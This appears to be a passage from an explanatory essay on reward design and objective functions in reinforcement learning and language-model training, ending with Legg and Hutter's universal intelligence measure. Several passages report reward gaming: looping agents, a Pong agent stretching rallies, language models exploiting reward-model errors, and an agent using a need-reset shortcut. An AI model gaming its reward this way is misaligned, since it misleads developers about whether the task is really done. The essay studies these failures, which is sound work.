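| Move right | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Move right and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Ride straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the careless bonus, the agent earns a point for every trip back and forth, so it can always raise its total by delaying its arrival. The agent loses exactly as much of the potential-based bonus by going back as it gained by going forward, so the detour is as bad as it was under the true reward.

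The proof is easiest to see without discounting. Over a whole ride, the bonuses add up to

(Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)) + (Φ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>)) + … + (Φ(*s*<sub>n</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>n−1</sub>)) = Φ(*s*<sub>n</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

The potentials in between cancel, so only those at the start and end matter. Every route from the left end to the goal gains the same 9 points. With discounting, the middle terms still cancel, and the potential of the final situation counts for less the longer the ride. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays best and the others keep their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus without this form can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment.

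The ideal potential is the value of each situation under the best policy, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows these values before training, but a rough estimate can help. In one test problem, an agent crosses a square grid from corner to corner and loses one point per step, and each move works as intended 80% of the time. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is an estimate of the number of steps left. On a 10-by-10 grid, the goal is 18 squares away, which gives an estimate of 22.5 steps, so the potential at the start is −22.5.

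*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting the agent off with better value estimates. Potential-based shaping therefore teaches the agent about a fixed objective, whereas the careless bonus replaces that objective with another one.

The benefits are smaller on some harder problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that a humanoid robot learned only slightly faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping, but that potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses.

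Many designers don't use the safe form. Knox and colleagues found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 self-driving papers they reviewed. Eight of these were among the papers they studied most closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed its safety. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the racing game, the reward for staying near the centre of the track kept the cars from taking the best line.

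### Objectives that depend on the past

An objective can also depend on the agent's history. For example, a novelty reward might give 1/√*n* points for the *n*th visit to a place, so the first visit earns 1 point, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The agent's earlier visits lower the reward, even though the place hasn't changed.

A novelty reward can keep an agent watching a screen of random static, because every frame is new. Rewarding *learning progress*, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions, avoids this. If the agent's average prediction error in some part of the environment falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it gets a reward of 0.2. Its error on the static never falls, so it gets no reward there.

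This kind of objective does reward learning from past actions. In the Two Coins Game, an agent rewarded for learning progress would earn points while it worked out how biased the coins were. After that it would earn almost none, no matter how many guesses it got right. The ordinary objective rewards correct guesses, however the player arrives at them.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between rewards that define the task and rewards that serve as "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn it. A reward for novelty can serve either purpose. A designer might reward novelty because exploring is the robot's task, or because it gets the robot to try enough things to discover how to open a door.

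Most reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current situation, the action and what immediately follows. A novelty reward isn't Markov unless the description of the situation includes a count of past visits. Some much simpler tasks have the same problem, such as Abel and colleagues' example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which one.

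A version with two junctions shows why no Markov reward can express this. The agent turns left or right at each junction. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for left and right at the first junction, and *c* and *d* the rewards for left and right at the second.

| Turns | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | *a* + *c* | Yes |
| Right, right | *b* + *d* | Yes |
| Left, right | *a* + *d* | No |
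| Right, left | *b* + *c* | No |

The scores of the two acceptable routes add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. So whatever the four numbers are, the acceptable routes can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. A designer could easily reward always going left or always going right, but couldn't reward an agent for going either way as long as it's consistent.

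Such tasks are common, at least among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or reports that none exists.

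An agent may also need to remember the past if its objective penalizes risk. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Suppose the two first amounts are equally likely, and the objective is the average total minus *k* times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first amount always gives a total of 1. If *k* is greater than 2, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first amount.

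Memory solves the problem in these cases. If the situation at the second junction includes the first turn, a reward of 1 for repeating that turn expresses the task perfectly. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so an agent can't learn about each one separately, and somebody has to decide what is worth remembering.

### Can one number per step express every goal?

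The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If this is true, an objective function of that form is enough to judge any agent, whatever its goal.

For some goals the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is to follow a particular policy that needs no memory, the designer can give a reward of +1 for every action that matches the policy and −1 for every other action. However, the designer must already know the right action in every situation.

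Bowling and colleagues asked which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories, and they prove that a Markov reward can express it exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
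- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third option doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for a utility function. They are sufficient if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the designer can then reward each step by the amount it raises the utility of the history so far. The fifth makes a Markov reward possible. Under it, an earlier step can weaken a preference but never reverse it. The junction task violates this condition because a left turn at the second junction is better after a left turn at the first and worse after a right turn.

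Bowling and colleagues exclude another of Abel and colleagues' examples for a different reason. In that example, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches, so the two policies produce identical histories. On this account, a goal concerns only what happens, so neither policy can serve it better. That seems right for most tasks, but a safety inspector might reasonably care what a car would do in an emergency that hasn't occurred. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) treats tasks about what is possible as one of three classes that Markov rewards can't always express, along with tasks that involve risk or several objectives.

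A hard constraint on an average can violate independence and continuity. Suppose the car behind the lorry must average at least 7 for safety over many drives, and should be as fast as possible within that limit. Overtaking at once scores 4 for safety, which is below the limit, so waiting for a gap is better. Now suppose the car stays behind the lorry on half of its drives. If it waits for a gap on the other half, it averages 8.5 for safety and 3.5 for speed. If it overtakes at once on the other half, it averages 7 for safety and 6 for speed, which is within the limit and faster. Overtaking is now better than waiting, and this reversal violates independence.

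Continuity also fails, because no gamble between waiting and overtaking is exactly as good as staying behind. Waiting is faster than staying behind and meets the limit exactly, so adding even a small chance of overtaking breaks the limit.

One could conclude that the reward hypothesis is false or that constraints on averages are a bad way to state a goal. The example gives some support to the second view, because the constraint lets the car overtake dangerously on half its drives as long as it is very careful on the others. Always putting safety first, with speed only as a tiebreaker, isn't a good alternative, because every drive carries some risk of a crash and the car would therefore never drive. People who drive accept a small risk in return for getting somewhere, as continuity requires.

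Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns about safety, speed and comfort separately can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the total has to learn again. They add that animals don't combine their needs into one signal, since they have to respond to pain immediately but can wait hours to eat.

These are good reasons to give an agent more information than a single number. The reward-conditioned drivers fit this advice because their network receives the weights as well as the reward and can change its driving style immediately. But when the car reaches the lorry, it still has to choose one action. If its choices meet the first four conditions, they maximise the expected value of some utility function, even if the program calculates safety and speed separately. An outside judge can then use that function to score the car.

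Completeness is the condition most likely to fail in practice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a reward function can't represent a goal whose parts can't be compared. Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. Bowling and colleagues suggest that justice and mercy may be incomparable, and also consider an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The taxi company may have no opinion on how many minutes of delay a slightly lower risk of injury is worth, but any weights the engineers choose will imply an answer.

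## How can an objective itself be learned?

The engineers of the autonomous taxi know what to measure, even if they can't settle the trade-offs, but for many goals nobody knows what to measure. A program can work out who won a game of Go by counting points on the final board, but no such count shows whether an answer to a question is helpful. Length, reading level and the number of facts are easy to compute, but an answer can do well on all three and still miss what the person wanted to know.

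Physical tasks can have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what that formula would be. Yet most people could look at two plates and say which eggs came out better. A program can try to infer a reward from a person's demonstration of a task, but this doesn't work well for a robot whose body moves nothing like a human's.

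### From a choice to a number

A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts how people would score an outcome. One way to train it is to show people two outcomes, A and B, and ask which they prefer. The model gives each outcome a number, *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, and these numbers imply a prediction:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>))

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A gives three sensible steps. Answer B is longer and sounds more confident, but recommends bleach. An untrained reward model happens to score A at 0.2 and B at 1.0, so the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is 1 / (1 + exp(0.8)) = 0.31, but the person chooses A.

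The training loss for this comparison is −log 0.31 = 1.17, the same cross-entropy that AlphaGo Zero uses for its moves. To reduce it, training raises *r*<sub>A</sub> and lowers *r*<sub>B</sub>, each in proportion to the probability the model gave the wrong choice, 0.69. With a step size of 0.5, *r*<sub>A</sub> rises to 0.545 and *r*<sub>B</sub> falls to 0.655. The predicted probability of the person's choice is now 0.47, and the loss is 0.75. In practice, the step changes the weights of a neural network, so the scores of similar answers change too. After thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that no person has seen.

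Christiano and colleagues point out that this works like Elo ratings, with outcomes in place of players. A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. As with Elo, only the differences between scores matter.

People sometimes press the wrong button, and a single slip can distort the model. If the model scores A ten points above B and the person chooses B, the loss is 10. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice from falling below 5%, which caps the loss at about 3.

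People could also call two outcomes equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The program discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare, but the reward model still gives each outcome a number, so it ranks them anyway, much as the weights in a driving reward imply exchange rates that nobody chose.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons on small problems. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks, and most later work on language models descends from theirs. Three processes run at the same time:

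1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward.
2. A person compares pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

Their best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, after which Hopper could repeatedly flip and land upright. They judged the result by watching it, since they had no reward function to score it with.

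To measure how well this worked, the researchers used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward, though each result with human feedback comes from a single run. With 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the true reward, agents did slightly better than those that received the true reward directly. The researchers suggest that the learned reward acted as a form of reward shaping by giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to success.

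Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking a car.

Developers now use the same formula to train language models, programs that produce text. The agent's observation is the user's request and its action is the answer. The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* even when the feedback doesn't come from people. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled because judges tend to favour one position.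 The team kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score answers higher just for being long.

### Rewards found by search

A designer can also find a reward function without asking anyone about individual outcomes, by training agents on many candidate functions and keeping the one whose agents do best by a separate performance measure. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) present this search as a simple model of evolution. They call the performance measure *fitness* and define the optimal reward function as the one that gives the highest average fitness over a range of environments, whether or not that function resembles fitness.

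In the main experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their locations vary from one life to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step.

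Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row is odd, since it gives a higher reward when the agent is thirsty. But the top row matters more because the agent is almost always hungry. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one had a penalty of this kind, and 0.04 was the best size. When the penalty was too large, the agent drank so often that it hardly ate.

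The penalty helps because the agent has limited time to learn. If only eating is rewarded, the agent gets no credit for drinking until it has also crossed the grid and eaten. The thirst penalty gives it that credit immediately. An agent with unlimited time could have learned about water from the food reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue more generally that a well-chosen reward can make up for an agent's limitations. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* recommends searching for a reward function in three kinds of problem: those with short agent lives, varied environments, or environments that change over time.

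A second experiment by Singh and colleagues produced something like curiosity. The food was in boxes, but every box was empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-opened box less unpleasant than a closed one. Agents with this reward opened empty boxes for half their lives and started eating as soon as food appeared, while agents with a reward based only on hunger only began learning then.

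A reward found by searching over one set of environments may fail in others. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards that help an agent solve small puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. Each reward is based on a set of needs, similar to appetites, that the agent can relieve by seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, or opening a door. The agent earns a reward equal to the drop in its total need, in addition to the reward for solving the puzzle.

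The selected reward helped on a puzzle not used in the search. It worked better than the puzzle's own reward, a novelty bonus and the best reward from a random search, but only 4 of 20 training runs solved the puzzle. With a hand-designed reward that recognised the right key and the locked door, all 20 did.

Metoyer then added an action that reset every need to zero. Using it on the first step earns 0.64 points, the most that the appetites can provide in a whole episode. On one of the training puzzles, the agent's success rate, averaged over the training run, fell from 83% to 14%, although the agent could have used the action and then solved the puzzle for more points. The search hadn't selected against rewards with this weakness because the action wasn't available during the search.

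### Checking the answer automatically

Developers of language models have three main kinds of objective to choose from, and often combine them.

| Objective | What it measures | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | Whether an answer passes an automatic check | Mathematics with known answers, code with tests, formal proofs |
| Rubric | How many listed criteria another model judges the answer to meet | Medicine, law, finance, detailed instructions |
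| Preference model | Which answer people, or a model in their place, would probably prefer | Conversation, writing, general helpfulness |

A verifiable reward is the closest equivalent to a win or a loss in Go. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by checking its final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and running its programs on test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer, but did not score the reasoning itself.

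For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers are right (reward 1) and twelve are wrong (reward 0), the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model then becomes more likely to write answers like the four right ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

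The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% after about 5.3 million answers, roughly the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiable rewards as the method of choice for training models to reason, and cites 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Microsoft.

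Practical advantages explain part of this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, notes that a program gives the same score every time, almost instantly and nearly for free, and advises making a task verifiable wherever possible. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen language models exploit the reward models' errors during long training.

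The check covers only what someone wrote into it, so R1-Zero could earn rewards with reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning also earns full reward, just as winning a game of Go rewards the winner's blunders.

For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added more training on written examples and then a last stage of reinforcement learning. That stage used verifiable rewards for all 1,700 steps and added preference rewards only in the last 400.

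| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

In the last stage of DeepSeek's training, the biggest gains were on general requests, which verifiable rewards don't cover. But another language model grades both tests of these requests, and DeepSeek used the prompt format of one of them, ArenaHard, to collect the judgements for its helpfulness reward model. Some of the rise on ArenaHard may therefore come from training on judgements similar to those used to score it.

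### Grading by rubric

A rubric splits a good answer into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

*r* = Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>j</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>

Here *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if another language model judges that the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if not, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the criterion's weight. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, this becomes a verifiable reward.

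One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows their weights applied to two made-up answers, one recommending all 780 units at once and the other recommending 150 without explanation.

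| Criterion | Weight | "Give 780" | "Give 150" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains what the test result means for treatment | 0.3 | No | No |
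| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The safe answer barely wins because, as with other weighted sums, good arithmetic can make up for a risky recommendation. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten, and this version did best overall.

The test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. A small model trained on a judge's plain mark out of ten scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge was given a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it was given a rubric based on that answer. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%.

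Rubrics seem to help, but probably by less than the HealthBench results suggest. HealthBench favours this method because it also consists of rubrics, and in the main experiments the same language model supplied the training rewards and graded the results. On a multiple-choice science test, which is a more independent check, rubrics gave a relative improvement of about 7% over the plain mark, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

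A more accurate grader doesn't always train a better model. Plesner and colleagues trained small models with different graders, then had three stronger models that took no part in training judge the results. On HealthBench, the grader GPT oss 20B agreed with the judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. The model trained with Gemma 4 26B, a grader that costs 45 cents per thousand tasks, scored 0.45. On the harder questions, Qwen3 8B agreed with the judges about as closely as Gemma did, but when it was used to train a copy of itself, the copy ended up worse than before training.

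One likely reason is that training compares answers to the same question. A grader that marks every answer 0.2 too low disagrees with the outside judges but ranks the answers correctly, so it does no harm. A grader with fewer errors can do more damage if its errors put bad answers ahead of good ones. Grader quality still matters, since the weakest grader in these comparisons left the smallest model well below its starting score.

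### Rubrics against preference models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two methods on one model with seven billion weights. A larger model wrote a checklist for each instruction and graded answers against it, using small programs to help check items where possible. The reward models were Skywork and ArmoRM, two leading preference models.

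| Test | Before | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, whole prompts) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

Checklists did best on the first three tests, which measure whether an answer follows explicit instructions, while Skywork did best on the last two, which compare general answers. The title is therefore too strong, though checklists were the only method that didn't make the model worse at anything in the table. The larger model's help doesn't fully explain the checklists' lead, because the FollowBench score was only 70.3 when the same model graded without them.

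Skywork was much better than checklists at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On the reasoning questions of one standard test, it was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for checklists. But models trained with Skywork didn't follow instructions better than models trained with checklists, which fits what Plesner and colleagues found with rubric graders.

Combining scoring methods can make up for the weaknesses of each. In one example, the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and one answer was correct while another jumbled several languages. An automatic check and a judge without a checklist each gave both answers 100 points. A judge with a checklist gave the correct answer 95 and the jumbled one 0. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also combines rubrics with checks by code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*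 (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that using verifiable rewards for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### When the yardstick moves

A learned objective can change while a program trains, unlike the rules of Go. Suppose a company's chatbot earns an average reward of 1.0 in January and 1.5 in March, but the company refitted its reward model in between. The company can score the saved January answers with the March model to interpret the rise. If those answers average 0.9, the chatbot has improved by the March model's standard. If they average 1.6, it has become slightly worse by that standard, and the whole rise came from the change in reward model. Even a rise of 0.5 on every answer may mean nothing, because adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the predicted preferences.

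Keeping the reward model fixed makes the scores comparable, but an agent can then score well without doing the task well. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned from the agent's clumsy early play and captured only part of what winning requires. Similarly, when DeepSeek trained a language model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the language model's results on Codeforces problems fell, a case of over-optimising a reward model.

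A judge therefore needs a measure that stays fixed and plays no part in training. Christiano and colleagues used the hidden true reward, and Singh and colleagues used fitness. Go programs also need an outside measure, although their objective never changes. In self-play, a program wins about half its games however strong it becomes, so its progress shows only in matches against other opponents, such as saved earlier versions.

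An outside measure loses some of its independence when researchers use it to choose a winner. Metoyer's guided search kept the three rewards with the highest success rates, which averaged 0.69 over a few training runs each but 0.56 on fresh runs. The average probably fell because picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick lucky ones, although the three best rewards from the random search did slightly better on fresh runs. The fresh runs are the fairer comparison, and in them the random search's best reward scored 0.63, while the guided search's best scored 0.60.

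For open-ended answers, the outside measure is usually another judgement, which can have the same biases as the reward. Plesner and colleagues used judges from three different companies to reduce this risk. Two human experts also reviewed 50 of one judge's verdicts and found no mistakes, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to 7%.

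## Does success at one objective show intelligence in general?

KataGo plays Go better than any human, but it can't play chess or explain its own moves. AlphaZero learned three games, though it had to train separately for each. If we measure an agent's intelligence by how well it does on an objective function, and the objective is winning at Go, then these programs are more intelligent than any human. Most people would say only that they are very good at Go.

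Speaking only of intelligence *at something* is consistent, but it makes "intelligent" mean no more than "skilled". A calculator that finds square roots would be highly intelligent at square roots, and a judge would learn nothing from a program's Go results about how it might do at another task.

Legg and Hutter also score an agent by objectives, but they use many instead of one. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they make that range as wide as possible.

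### Adding up every environment

Their measure, *universal intelligence*, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*.

- π is the agent's policy, which may use everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is an environment. It produces the rewards as well as the observations, so each environment comes with its own objective.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1.
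- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on structure more than on size. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a very short program can print it in a loop. Most irregular strings of that length require a program about as long as the string itself.

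The factor 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of *K*(μ) halves it. The weights have to be uneven, since nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor. An agent that expects simple explanations will be right more often if simple environments count for more.

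The sum has the same form as a Go program's average result against a set of opponents, except that a formula determines each environment's weight.

Suppose only three environments exist, with made-up lengths of 2, 4 and 10 bits. The specialist plays Go perfectly but earns nothing in the other two environments, while the generalist earns something in all three.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
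|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button that always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Win at Go | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.001 | 0.175 |

The generalist scores about 180 times as much, mostly from the first environment. Its reward of 0.1 at Go adds only 0.0001.

A real program for Go would be much longer than 10 bits. If it took 1,000 bits, the game's weight would be about 10<sup>−301</sup>, and going from random moves to perfect play would barely change the 301st decimal place of an agent's score. No single hard task matters much to this measure, but hard tasks can still matter together because there are far more long programs than short ones.

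### From Deep Blue to AIXI

Legg and Hutter apply the measure to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Its universal intelligence is very low because chess has a small weight in the measure and Deep Blue scores poorly at everything else.

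"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" ranks the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. When this learner sees something familiar, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

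The basic learner still can't learn some simple patterns. For example, one environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from the previous one. The basic learner can't learn this because its table has no column for the previous action, but a version that stores the last two steps can.

Another environment is a playground slide. In round *k*, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2<sup>−*k*−4</sup>, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Resting in rounds 1 and 2 gives a total of 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing in round 1 and sliding in round 2 gives 0.25. An agent that looks only at the next reward will rest, apart from an occasional random climb, so Legg and Hutter add an agent that maximises the sum of the next two rewards.

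They rank each of these learners above the one before, arguing that it can do everything the previous one could and more. The argument is informal and a little hasty, because a table that covers two steps has many more entries than one that covers a single step. The larger table takes longer to fill, and the agent loses reward in the meantime.

Hutter devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction has the highest possible universal intelligence. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and works out which action leads to the most expected reward over the whole future.

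Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute *K*. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for its task, you would have to run all the shorter ones, but some of them never stop, and no general method can tell you which.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test serve different purposes, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, though nobody can fully check whether a sequence meets that definition. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all. This is a good reason to keep the definition of intelligence separate from any particular test, but it doesn't show that Legg and Hutter have chosen the right definition.

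### A complex environment can be an easy one

*K* does not measure how hard an environment is. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward, so even doing nothing is optimal there.

One proposal is to call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. This works for an environment that always gives the same reward, but it fits Go badly. With practically unlimited time, a short program could play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation. Go is hard because nobody has that much time, and a program's length doesn't tell us how long it takes to run.

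Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because of Occam's razor. An agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and the razor applies to those guesses whether or not the details affect its reward. As a result, part of every agent's score comes from environments where its choices make no difference. These environments add the same amount to every agent's score, so they don't change the ranking.

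### An intelligence test made of random programs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the definition into a test that runs on an ordinary computer. The test avoids calculating *K* by drawing programs at random. If you generate a program by flipping a coin for each bit, a particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Short programs therefore come up more often, so a plain average over the sample favours simple environments. An earlier test tried to calculate complexity directly, and finding it for one program of 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion others.

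Legg and Veness wrote their environments in an extended version of BF, a programming language with just eight symbols. The test works like this:

1. The computer generates a random program and strips out pointless code, such as a plus sign followed directly by a minus.
2. In each round, the program receives the agent's recent actions as input. Its first output becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and its next output becomes the observation.
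3. If the program runs for more than 1,000 steps in any round, the computer discards it. This removes programs that never stop, along with some that are only slow.
4. The computer runs each program twice, once with all the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

An agent's score, its *algorithmic intelligence quotient*, is its average reward over the sample, usually 10,000 programs.

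In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked, from worst to best: random play; an agent that tracks the average reward of each action but ignores its observations; three increasingly refined versions of the standard algorithm Q-learning; and MC-AIXI, a simplified approximation of AIXI. Legg and Veness had expected this order. MC-AIXI did less well in shorter trials because it learns a more complicated model of its environment, which takes longer.

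The environments were not all trivial. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the distribution, but a significant share had 20 or more. Once programs reached 30 symbols, the researchers could not understand many of the environments.

The test could have produced an absurd ranking of these algorithms but didn't, which gives the definition some support. But the experiment didn't include a chess program or people, so the claim about Deep Blue is still supported only by argument.

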